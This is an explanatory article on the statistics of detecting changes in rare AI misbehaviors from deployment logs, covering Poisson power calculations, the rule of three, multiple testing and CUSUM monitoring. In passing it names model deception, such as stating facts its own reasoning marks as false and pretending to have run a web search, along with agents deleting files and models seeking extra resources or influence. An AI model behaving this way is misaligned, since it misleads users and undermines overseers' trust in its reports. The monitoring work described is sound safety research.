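# Statistical limits on detecting shifts in rare AI behaviors from deployment logs

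## What deployment logs record and what counts as a shift

A deployment log is a developer's record of the requests users sent to an AI system and the responses the model generated. Developers search these logs to find out how often a model does something it should not, such as inventing the result of a web search or helping with a crime. Some of these behaviors occur in a few of every thousand responses, while others may occur once in a million. When a behavior is that rare, the number of instances varies by chance from week to week, and this variation can hide a real change in the model.

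A developer that looks for such a change and reports that it saw no increase is describing only the data it has. To claim that any increase in the model's rate of the behavior was smaller than a doubling, the developer needs enough data that a doubling would very probably have shown. With only a handful of instances, it can truthfully report seeing no increase but has no grounds for excluding a doubling.

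### What a log holds and who can read it

The basic unit is the interaction, meaning one model response to one user turn. For each interaction, the log normally holds the user's message, the earlier turns of the conversation and the response. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer (their chain of thought), and many call tools, sending a request to a browser or another program and continuing with the result. Some behaviors can be counted only if the log includes the reasoning and tool calls. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT traffic by OpenAI staff, tracks "fabricated facts", in which the model presents information as true although its own reasoning indicates that it is not. Without the reasoning, such a response looks like an ordinary mistake.

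Even a complete transcript leaves out parts of the environment an agent worked in. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools. It may make hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on the state of files and network services at the time. A transcript may show that an agent deleted a folder without showing what was in it. Williams and colleagues studied about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's employees. They included only runs for which they also had the full state of the code.

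Developers do not analyze everything they store. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow their data to be used for model improvement, with account identifiers removed first. It excluded temporary chats, employee traffic, business accounts, Codex, conversations with file attachments and everything that came through the API, the interface other companies use to build the models into their own products. About 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 remained. A count from this sample would not show an increase in a behavior that occurred only among business customers.

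Outsiders have much less data. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT messages by topic, plan and user group, again without business accounts or Codex. It covers what people use ChatGPT for, not how the model misbehaves. Researchers who want actual conversations can use public collections such as WildChat, which contains chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But these researchers still lack the newer models' reasoning. Williams and colleagues simulated this limitation by withholding the reasoning from their classifier. Their WildChat-based estimates of misalignment rates then differed from the production rates by a factor of 3.1 on average, compared with 2.5 with the reasoning. The difference was not statistically significant, and they expect the reasoning to matter more for some behaviors than for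 others.

### From a behavior to a count

Counting a behavior requires a definition of it. Williams and colleagues use 20 one-line definitions. "Calculator hacking", for example, means that the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. A classifier, called a grader, then labels each logged interaction as showing the behavior or not, since no staff could read a million conversations. Their graders were copies of GPT-5 Thinking, and each labeled only the last response in the conversation it received. The study divides the number of flagged responses by the number examined and reports the result per 100,000 responses. This rate can differ from the true rate of the behavior because a grader misses some real instances and flags some harmless responses. These errors distort the count of a rare behavior far more than that of a common one.

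The denominator of a rate needs as much care as the definition of the behavior. If conversations average ten responses, a behavior that occurs in one response per million occurs in roughly one conversation per 100,000, so a change of unit can look like a tenfold change in the rate. The rate per interaction also depends on how often the behavior is possible. Calculator hacking, for example, can happen only where the model has a browser. If a developer gives the browser to twice as many users, the rate per interaction doubles, but the rate per opportunity, which counts only interactions where the behavior was possible, stays the same.

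### Why a count changes

If a count doubles from one month to the next, and the increase is larger than chance would explain, the model, its users, or the grader may have changed.

A change in the model usually means a new version with new weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model turns input into output. A system can also change between releases. The developer may keep training the model on fresh data while it is in service (continual learning), or the system may store notes from past sessions and feed them into later ones (memory). In all these cases, the same request has a different probability of producing the behavior than it had before. That probability is the model's disposition, and a "shift" is a change in it. Memory fits this definition slightly less well because the weights stay fixed and some of the stored content came from the user. A new system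 prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of each conversation, also leaves the weights fixed. Both count as changes in the model here because they alter what the deployed system does with a given request.

A behavior's count can change because users change how they use the model, even if the model's dispositions stay the same. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of an analysis by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, reports that over 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work in mid-2025, up from 53% a year earlier. A behavior that occurred only in non-work messages would have become about a third more frequent overall with no change in the model. Individual users' habits also change. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

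A developer that rewrites the grader's instructions or switches to a newer grader model changes the count without changing what users receive. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores on a set of difficult test prompts because the graders had changed since the model's release. A developer can regrade deployment logs in the same way only if it still has the old conversations.

Only a change in the model is a shift in its dispositions, but the count alone cannot show whether the model, the requests or the grader changed. One way to separate these causes is replay, in which the old and new models each generate the next response from the same recorded start of a past conversation, and one grader scores both. With the requests and the grader fixed, any difference beyond chance comes from the models or from flaws in the replay. Weekly production rates are much harder to interpret.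 In the study by Williams and colleagues, the rate of the typical behavior varied more during a single model's service life than between one model and its successor, although the reverse was true for the most variable behaviors. They warn that system prompt updates and other adjustments during deployment confound this comparison. So a developer cannot attribute the weekly movement to new weights, or all of it to users.

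### How often "once in a million" happens

At the largest services, a one-in-a-million behavior is routine. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University; Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* put the figure for December 2024 at 1 billion. If each message draws one response, a behavior with a rate of one per million occurred about 2,500 times a day in mid-2025, or once every 35 seconds. Weekly users have since grown from over 700 million to more than 1.2 billion, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), a Russian report that cites Bloomberg. At the same number of messages per user, that would make roughly 4.3 billion messages and 4,300 instances a day, though each person may well send more messages than before.

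Tests before release cover far fewer queries than deployment does. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that may handle billions of queries a day. If a behavior occurs once in a million queries, a test of 10,000 representative prompts has a 99% chance of containing no instance of it.

Detection depends on the expected count, which is the behavior's rate multiplied by the number of interactions the grader has labeled. Additional traffic helps only if it is graded. The largest sample in the study by Williams and colleagues held about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, with one response graded in each. For a behavior that occurs in one response per million, the expected count is 0.7, and about half of all samples of that size would contain no instances. OpenAI states that the replay method, as used in these experiments,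 cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate five times as high as one in a million.

Later calculations use an example in which a behavior's baseline rate doubles from 1 to 2 per million interactions, a rate ratio of 2. Three services log 10,000, 1 million and 100 million interactions a day. The grader labels every interaction correctly, so chance is the only obstacle to detecting the shift. On average, the small service would log one instance every 100 days before the change and one every 50 days after it. The middle service would go from one a day to two, and the large service from 100 a day to 200.

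### Chance, false alarms and power

An expected count of one a day does not mean one instance every day. If instances occur independently and at a steady rate, the daily number follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count from the expected count alone. For an expected count μ, the probability of exactly k instances is μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. For one day at the middle service, the formula gives these probabilities:

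| Instances in the day | Rate unchanged (1 expected) | Rate doubled (2 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 14.3% |

The developer has to choose a count at which to raise the alarm. A false alarm is one raised when the rate has not changed, and in the standing example the developer tolerates a 5% chance of one. The test is one-sided, so only an increase can set it off. An alarm at three instances would go off on 8.0% of ordinary days, which is above the 5% limit. The threshold therefore has to be four, which ordinary days reach 1.9% of the time.

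Power is the probability that the test detects a change of a stated size when that change has happened. The target in the running example is 80%. With a single day of logs from the middle service, power is 14.3%, so the test misses a doubling of the rate on about six days out of seven. A doubling is easy to detect at the large service. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so ordinary daily counts there vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and a count near 200 is unmistakable.

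These figures assume that instances occur independently, which can be false in real logs. For example, one user may find a prompt that produces the behavior and send it repeatedly. If instances at the middle service came in bursts of four, with the same average of one instance a day, a single burst would reach the threshold, and false alarms would occur on 22% of ordinary days instead of 1.9%.

To rule out a doubling with 95% confidence, the developer needs a count so low that a doubled rate would produce that count or a lower one at most 5% of the time. At the middle service, a doubled rate would still produce no instances on 13.5% of days, so even a count of zero on one day can't rule out a doubling.

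## How many interactions it takes to detect or rule out a change

One day of logs from the middle service is too little to reliably detect a doubling or to rule one out. How much data the developer needs depends on the size of the change and on whether the goal is to detect it or rule it out. The calculations again assume a perfect grader, independent instances, a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power.

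### A sample with no instances

Suppose a developer grades n interactions and finds no instance of the behavior. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−np). The developer can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate for which this probability is below 5%. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = 2.996, so rates above about 3/n are ruled out, a result known as the rule of three. Three million interactions without an instance therefore rule out rates above about one per million. The small service takes 300 days to log that many interactions, the middle service three days, and the large service 43 minutes.

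The rule comes from medicine, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, found it in the literature as early as 1975. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explained it to surgeons who were claiming no deaths in their series of operations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied it to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful responses from a model. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

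The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. A developer would also expect to see three million interactions without the behavior if the rate were one per billion. Drug regulators use 3/n to assign a frequency to some side effects that no trial participant had. According to the drug-safety review, this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

The rule also applies only to samples with no instances. At the baseline rate of one per million, 3 million interactions have only a 5% chance of containing none. The developer is more likely to find two or three, and each instance raises the bound, to 4.74/n after one, 6.30/n after two and 7.75/n after three. These exact limits come from the chi-square distribution, and *Calculation of sample size guaranteeing the required width* (2018) includes code for the two-sided version. With three instances in 3 million interactions,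 the developer can exclude only rates above 2.6 per million.

The approximation 3/n is too crude for very small samples, so they need the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this formula to false alarms. If a detector raises no alarm on two streams of data in which nothing changed, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%. After twelve such streams, the bound is 22%. With this formula, it would take 59 streams without an alarm to show that the rate is below 5%.

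### Detecting an increase from a known baseline

Now suppose the developer knows the baseline rate from long records and wants to know whether the current rate is higher. Let λ be the expected count at the baseline rate and R the rate ratio, so the expected count after the change is Rλ. The two counts have different standard deviations, √λ and √(Rλ), which complicates the comparison, but taking square roots removes most of this difference. If X is a Poisson count with a mean of more than a few, 2√X has a standard deviation of about 1 regardless of the mean.

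On this scale the calculation is short. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the alarm threshold has to be 1.645 above the baseline value, 2√λ. For 80% power, the value after the change, 2√(Rλ), has to be a further 0.842 above the threshold. The condition is therefore

2(√(Rλ) − √λ) = 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487,

which gives λ = 1.546 / (√R − 1)². For a doubling, √2 − 1 is 0.414 and λ is 9.0. At one instance per million, that means 9 million interactions.

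Counts are whole numbers, so an exact Poisson test can't have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% and power of exactly 80%. With 9 million interactions, the developer raises the alarm if it finds 15 or more instances. This happens 4.1% of the time if the rate is unchanged and 79% of the time if it has doubled. At 9.1 million interactions, the power reaches 80%. The table gives the same check for other changes, along with the time each service needs to log enough interactions. For a tenfold increase, the formula gives 0.33 million interactions, but the exact test needs 0.3 million.

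| Rate ratio | Interactions | Alarm at | False alarms | Power | Small service | Middle service | Large service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 650 million | 693 instances | 4.9% | 80% | 178 years | 650 days | 6.5 days |
| 1.5 | 31 million | 41 instances | 4.9% | 81% | 8.5 years | 31 days | 7.4 hours |
| 2 | 9 million | 15 instances | 4.1% | 79% | 2.5 years | 9 days | 2.2 hours |
| 10 | 0.3 million | 2 instances | 3.7% | 80% | 30 days | 7.2 hours | 4.3 minutes |

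For ratios close to 1, λ is roughly 6.2 / (R − 1)², so detecting an increase half as large takes four times as many interactions. The number needed is inversely proportional to the behavior's baseline rate. At a baseline of one in 10,000, a developer could detect a doubling with 90,000 interactions, which the small service would log in nine days.

The square-root method is good for planning, but the developer should run the test on the untransformed counts. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) compared the two approaches on simulated data with a mean of 0.1 instances per observation. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, a Poisson test found 50% of the changes, while a test that transformed the counts and treated them as normally distributed found 20%.

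### Estimating the baseline from earlier logs

A developer seldom knows the baseline rate exactly and usually has to estimate it from a reference window of earlier logs, where the count also varies by chance. The difference between two values of 2√X has a standard deviation of √2 instead of 1, so the required gap grows from 2.487 to 3.517. Since λ is proportional to the square of the gap, λ doubles. Detecting a doubling of the rate then takes about 18 million interactions in each window, or 36 million in all. The middle service would need 18 days of logs from before the change and 18 from after it.

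An exact version of this test uses the split of instances between the two windows. If the rate has not changed, each instance is equally likely to fall in either window, whereas after a doubling, two thirds fall in the later one on average. Suppose the two windows together contain 54 instances, the expected total after a doubling. The developer can raise the alarm if at least 34 are in the later window. The probability of that many is 3.8% with no change and 77% after a doubling.

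Published calculations for more common behaviors agree with this method. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses a study that reports a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of data). Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. The square-root method gives 3,900, using 1.96 in place of 1.645 because the test looks for changes in both directions. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur calculates 3,679 prompts per model, and the square-root method gives 3,600. In both cases, the expected count in the sample with the lower rate is 16 to 18. Detecting the same 2.25-fold rise as in Kaplan's example from a baseline of one per million would take about 16 million interactions per model.

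Kaur also notes that comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the rate of one. To put a model's harm rate below 1% with 95% confidence, 299 prompts without a failure are enough, less than a tenth of what each model needs in the comparison at a 1% harm rate. A developer also can't detect a change between two windows by comparing their rule-of-three bounds. If 1 million interactions before an update and 3 million after it contain no instances, the bounds are three per million and one per million, but the difference comes entirely from the sample sizes. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare medical interventions can lead to incoherent assessments.

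The two windows don't have to be the same size. If λ₀ and λ₁ are the expected baseline counts in the reference window and the later window, the condition for detecting a doubling is

1/λ₀ + 1/λ₁ = 1/9.

With 90 million interactions in the reference window, the developer needs 10 million later ones for 80% power. With 12 million, it needs 36 million later ones. With fewer than 9 million, no amount of later traffic is enough, so a developer that deletes its old logs can't make up for them by collecting more new ones.

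All of these figures grow if instances come in clusters. Kaplan's test asked most questions in six paraphrases, and because the answers were similar, the variance of a comparison was up to three times as large. The required sample grows in the same proportion. If instances in a deployment log come in bursts of four, the developer is effectively counting bursts, and detecting a doubling from a known baseline takes 36 million interactions instead of 9 million.

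### Testing many behaviors at once

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviors. If a developer tests 20 behaviors separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so each test is allowed a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. This keeps the overall rate at or below 5% even if the behaviors tend to rise and fall together, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities.

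A false-alarm rate of 0.25% raises the threshold from 1.645 to 2.807 standard deviations. Detecting a doubling from a known baseline then takes about 19 million interactions, roughly twice the figure for one behavior, and an exact Poisson calculation gives the same result. If the developer also has to estimate the baseline from an equal window, each window needs about 39 million. Each further behavior adds less, and testing 200 in total would raise the known-baseline figure to 27 million. The same graded sample can be used for every behavior if the grader checks each interaction for all of them. Testing the same behavior every day also raises the chance of a false alarm, but continuous monitoring has separate methods to control this.

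### A limit on every test

No other statistical test would need much less data, because the logs produced under the old and new rates are so similar. Total variation distance measures this similarity as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. For the label on a single interaction, it is the difference between the two rates, |p − q|. When the rate rises from 1 to 2 per million, the distance is one in a million.

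Any alarm rule triggers on some set of possible logs. The probability of that set is the false-alarm rate under the old behavior rate and the power under the new one. The difference between the two therefore can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of whole logs at the old and new rates. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on hypothesis tests, and concludes that every test risks either a false alarm or a missed change unless the distributions barely overlap.

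The distance between logs of n interactions is at most n times the distance for one. *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), a paper on a problem in physics, contains a short proof. Imagine generating the old log and the new log side by side, in such a way that each pair of labels matches as often as possible. A pair differs with probability |p − q|, so the probability of any difference between the two logs is at most n|p − q|. If the logs are identical, the alarm rule gives the same result for both. It follows that

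power ≤ false-alarm rate + n|p − q|.

With 100,000 interactions and a rise from 1 to 2 per million, the second term is 0.1, so power is at most 15%. The best achievable power is about 10%, which the developer can reach by raising the alarm at two or more instances and tossing a coin to decide when there is exactly one. Always raising the alarm at one instance would produce a false alarm 9.5% of the time, above the 5% limit, and waiting for two would reduce power to 1.8%.

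For larger samples this bound becomes useless, since at 1 million interactions it exceeds 100%. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (2024) shows that the single-trial distances alone don't allow a much better general bound. With yes-or-no labels, however, the two rates supply more information. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that is correct up to a constant factor. The distance is roughly the smallest of three quantities:

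1, n|p − q| and √n · |p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q)).

For rates of 1 and 2 per million, the total variation distance between the two count distributions grows in proportion to n up to about 170,000 interactions, then only with the square root of n. At 1 million interactions, which is one day of labels from the middle service, the exact Poisson calculation gives a distance of 0.33, so no test on those labels can have more than 38% power at a 5% false-alarm rate.

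When the labels are independent, their total contains all their information about the rate, and the most powerful test raises an alarm when that total is high. The developer therefore can't reduce the 9 million much by analyzing the same labels differently, but it might do better by recording other data. If a new model version also changes more common features of its responses, a test on those features could detect the new version sooner, but it would not show that the rare behavior had become more frequent.

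### Ruling out a change

To rule out an increase, the developer starts by assuming that the rate has risen by at least a stated factor, called the margin, and rejects this assumption only if the count is low enough. It has to choose the margin before looking at the count, because otherwise it could pick one that the data happen to exclude.

*When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (Hait, 2026) traces this reasoning to 1954 work by Hodges and Lehmann on whether an effect is large enough to matter. Procedures for testing whether two drug products act equivalently in the body followed in the 1980s. The method also extends to counts that vary more than Poisson counts do. *Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2017) gives sample sizes for such counts, with the margin stated as a rate ratio. In its simulations, the power was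 nearly always within 1% of the target.

A developer could use 10 million interactions to try to rule out a doubling in the rate of the one-in-a-million behavior. If the rate had doubled, the expected count would be 20, and the developer would see 12 or fewer instances 3.9% of the time. A count of 12 or fewer therefore rules out a doubling with 95% confidence. If the rate has not changed, the developer will see 12 or fewer instances 79% of the time. So ruling out a doubling takes about 10 million interactions, slightly more than detecting one. If the baseline is an estimate, it takes about 20 million in each window.

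The same 10 million interactions can support four conclusions. The last three columns give the probability of each if the rate is unchanged, has risen by half or has doubled.

| Instances | Conclusion | Unchanged | Up by half | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | A doubling is ruled out | 79% | 27% | 4% |
| 13 to 15 | No increase detected, a doubling not ruled out | 16% | 30% | 12% |
| 16 to 28 | An increase detected, its size relative to a doubling unclear | 5% | 43% | 81% |
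| 29 or more | The rate has more than doubled | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% |

Hait would call both middle rows unresolved, because the confidence interval for the rate includes values on both sides of the margin. Many reports of "no change" belong in the second row. The table also shows that the figure of 10 million holds only if the rate has not changed. If the rate has risen by half, ruling out a doubling with 80% power takes about 43 million interactions, because the developer must then distinguish a ratio of 1.5 from a ratio of 2.

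With enough data, a developer can detect an increase and rule out a doubling at the same time. For example, if the baseline predicts 100 instances in 100 million interactions, a count of 140 would do both. Hait warns that in very large samples, a test can detect changes too small to matter. The large service could detect a 5% increase, such as a rise from 1 to 1.05 per million, in 25 days. Whether that increase deserves a response depends on how much harm each instance does, which a significance test doesn't measure.

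### What "no significant change" leaves open

A small sample will probably produce a count below the alarm threshold whether or not the rate has risen. The small service logs 100,000 interactions in ten days. The chance that they contain no instances of the behavior is 90% at the baseline rate and 82% at twice that rate. By the rule of three, finding no instances in a sample of this size rules out only rates above 30 per million, a thirtyfold increase.

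Kaur measures the value of such a result by how much it should change someone's opinion. Someone who thought a doubling and no change were equally likely would lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 47.5% after these ten days. Lowering the odds of a doubling by a factor of ten takes 2.3 million interactions without an instance. Even if the rate has stayed at baseline, a sample of that size contains no instances only about 10% of the time.

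A developer needs at least about 1.5 million interactions to exclude a doubling, even if the behavior never appears in them. The upper limit on the possible increase falls slowly as the sample grows. If the count equals the number expected at the baseline rate, the developer can exclude rates above 4.7 times the baseline with 1 million interactions, above 1.7 times with 10 million and above 1.2 times with 100 million.

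*Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of claims that models improve through self-training, recommends that researchers state a test's power whenever they report finding nothing. One of its own tests had 80% power to detect a success rate of 2.4% on a previously unsolved problem. The highest rate any self-trained model reached on such a problem was one in 128, or 0.8%, so the test would probably have missed it.

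For every finding of no drift, Kaplan also reports the largest drift that could not be ruled out. One comparison of two fine-tuned models used 30 questions and found that any difference in how often they declined extra resources or influence was within 3 percentage points. Several other comparisons used the same questions and also found no drift, but could not rule out a difference of 5 points. Kaplan says these results mean "only that nothing was detected."

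A developer can do the same with deployment logs. The small service logs 3.65 million interactions a year, which would contain three or four instances on average at the baseline rate. If the developer finds four, they can report no significant increase and state that any increase is smaller than a factor of 2.5. To have a good chance of ruling out a doubling, they would need about two years and nine months of logs from an unchanged model.

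## Watching the logs continuously

The sample sizes so far assume that the developer chooses a window in advance, counts the instances in it once and stops. But deployment logs keep growing and nobody knows when a change will come, so a developer that wants to detect it promptly has to check repeatedly.

### Why a daily test raises too many alarms

The one-day test for the middle service has a 1.9% chance of a false alarm, so a developer that ran it every day would get one about every 53 days.

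The developer could instead add each day's logs to a growing sample and test the total. Successive tests then share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives figures that Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969. If researchers test growing data at equal intervals using a 5% test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14.2% after five tests, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. Daily testing reaches 1,000 tests in less than three years. If testing continues without limit, a false alarm is eventually certain.

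Medical researchers faced this problem in clinical trials. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that testing the data ten times at the 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm to nearly 20%, and that testing at 1.07% each time brings it back to 5%. With a later method, alpha spending, researchers decide in advance how much of the 5% they may use by each stage of the trial, so they don't have to fix the number of tests. Both methods depend on the trial ending. If a developer spread a 5% chance of a false alarm over an unlimited future, less and less of it would be left for each new day, and later changes would take longer to detect.

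Methods from change-point detection, the branch of statistics that deals with this situation, usually allow some false alarms but limit how often they occur. The standard measure is the average run length, the mean number of interactions before an alarm when nothing has changed. Among rules with the same average run length, the best has the shortest detection delay, the number of interactions between a change and the alarm.

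### A running sum of evidence

The most widely used rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running score of how much better the recent data fit a changed rate than the old one.

For the standing example, let k be the number of instances in a stretch of n million interactions. At one instance per million the expected count is n, and after a doubling it is 2n. Dividing the Poisson probability of k instances at the doubled rate by the probability at the baseline rate gives the likelihood ratio, 2^k · e^(−n). Its logarithm is

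k · ln 2 − n.

Each instance adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score, and each million interactions subtracts 1. The CUSUM doesn't let the score fall below zero. Without that floor, a long quiet period would push the score so low that a later change would take a very long time to detect.

Each instance the grader flags adds 0.693 to the score, and each million interactions subtracts 1, but the score never falls below zero. Suppose the score is zero and the grader flags an instance, raising it to 0.69. After another 500,000 interactions without an instance, the score has fallen to 0.19, and a second instance raises it to 0.89. If the next million interactions contain no instances, it returns to zero. At the baseline rate of one instance per million interactions, the score falls by an average of 0.31 per million, so it keeps returning to zero. If the rate doubles, the score rises by an average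 of 2 × 0.693 − 1, or about 0.39, per million. The developer raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

This amounts to testing every possible starting date at once. With a threshold of 5.52, for example, the alarm goes off if any stretch of logs ending now contains at least 10 instances in 1 million interactions, 21 in 9 million or 37 in 20 million. The single test on 9 million interactions needed only 15. Continuous monitoring requires more instances because the test is repeated constantly and the change could have begun at any time.

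Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed ranking all rules with at least a given average run length by their worst average delay, considering every possible date of the change and all possible data before it. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) explains that the worst case for the CUSUM is a change that arrives when the score is at zero. Lorden showed that the CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion at any permitted frequency of false alarms.

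These proofs dealt with separate, independent observations. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* extends the result to a broad class of continuous-time processes, including a Poisson process whose rate changes. So no other rule can do better than the CUSUM by Lorden's criterion if the instances are independent and the developer knows the rates before and after the change. The criterion assumes that harm grows in proportion to the delay in detection. If it grows exponentially instead, the ordinary CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule.

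### The price of fewer false alarms

The time between false alarms grows approximately exponentially with the threshold h, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. As long as the rate is unchanged, the likelihood ratio has an average of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches e^h from any given starting point is at most e^(−h). If the developer counts one fresh start per million interactions, this gives about e^h million interactions between false alarms. After the rate doubles, the score needs about h/0.386 million interactions to reach h.

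For one false alarm per billion interactions, h is ln(1000), or 6.9, and the delay is 6.9/0.386, about 18 million interactions. This is a first-order figure. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2022) uses the same logarithmic threshold and shows that it is optimal in the limit of very rare false alarms. At practical frequencies it is too cautious, because it ignores the amount by which the last instance carries the score past the threshold, among other things. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* gives a correction for this. For the doubling, the equations for the mean time to an alarm can also be solved directly. For thresholds above about 3, to a very close approximation,

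interactions between false alarms = 4.10e^h − 3.26h − 3.97 million,

mean delay = 2.59h − 1.96 million.

One false alarm per billion interactions then needs a threshold of only 5.52, and the mean delay is 12.3 million interactions.

| One false alarm per | Threshold | Mean delay | First-order delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million interactions | 3.33 | 6.7 million | 11.9 million |
| 1 billion | 5.52 | 12.3 million | 17.9 million |
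| 10 billion | 7.80 | 18.2 million | 23.8 million |
| 100 billion | 10.10 | 24.2 million | 29.8 million |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 6 million interactions to the delay. At one false alarm per billion interactions, the middle service would have a false alarm every 1,000 days and would detect a doubling in 12 days. The large service would have a false alarm every ten days at that setting. It could instead use the setting in the last row of the table, which would give it one false alarm every 1,000 days and a delay of just under six hours. The small service would take more than three years to detect a doubling, even at one false alarm per billion interactions.

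Continuous monitoring detects a shift faster than a series of separate tests. If the middle service tested each block of nine days with the earlier threshold of 15 instances, it would have a false alarm every 217 days on average and would take an average of 11.4 days to detect a doubling that began at the start of a block. A CUSUM with the same false alarm rate takes 8.5 days.

A false alarm can come well before the average of 1,000 days. *Asymptotic Exponentiality* shows that the time to a false alarm is close to exponentially distributed, so the risk is about the same every day. The middle service would have roughly a 31% chance of a false alarm in its first year. Watching 20 behaviors would make false alarms 20 times as frequent unless the developer raised each threshold. Raising the thresholds enough to keep the total at one false alarm per billion interactions would lengthen the detection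 delay for each behavior to about 20 million interactions.

These figures are also sensitive to their assumptions. If instances come in bursts of four at the same average rate, each burst adds 2.77 to the score, and a CUSUM built for one false alarm per billion interactions would give one every 33 million. The developer would have to triple the threshold to restore the intended false alarm rate, and the detection delay would grow to 36 million interactions.

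An error in the baseline causes similar problems. If the true rate is 1.2 per million and the developer assumes 1, false alarms come every 178 million interactions instead of every billion. An error of that size is likely with a short reference window, since a count of 25 instances has a standard deviation of 20%. The developer could treat 1.2 as the highest plausible baseline and set the CUSUM to detect a rise from 1.2 to 2. If the true baseline is lower, false alarms become rarer than planned, but a change to 2 per million now takes 19 million interactions to detect. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) finds more generally that a CUSUM built for uncertain rates is expected to be slower than one built for the correct rates. When the baseline is uncertain, *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) instead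 fixes the delay the developer can tolerate and then makes false alarms as rare as possible.

### When the size of the change is unknown

A CUSUM compares the baseline rate with one specific new rate, which the developer has to choose without knowing what the true new rate will be. If it is set to detect a doubling, its statistic rises on average only when the true rate is more than 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times the baseline. Below that, it raises an alarm only if enough instances happen to occur close together. The table gives the mean detection delay, in millions of interactions, for three settings, each with a false alarm rate of one per billion interactions.

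| Actual rate ratio | CUSUM set for 1.5 | Set for 2 | Set for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33 | 38 | 156 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 44 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Setting the CUSUM for an increase somewhat smaller than the real one slows detection only slightly, but setting it for a much larger one makes it slow to detect moderate changes. A developer that would act on a 50% increase should therefore set the CUSUM for 50%, even if it expects larger increases.

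The generalized likelihood ratio estimates the new rate from the data, so the developer doesn't have to choose one in advance. For every possible starting date, the developer finds the rate that best fits the logs since then and scores the data with that rate. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) develops a continuous-time version for monitoring failures, whose score can rise only when a failure occurs, just as the simple CUSUM rises only with an instance. The number of starting dates grows with the log, however, so a direct implementation needs more memory and time every day. Limiting the search to a recent window solves this, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown.

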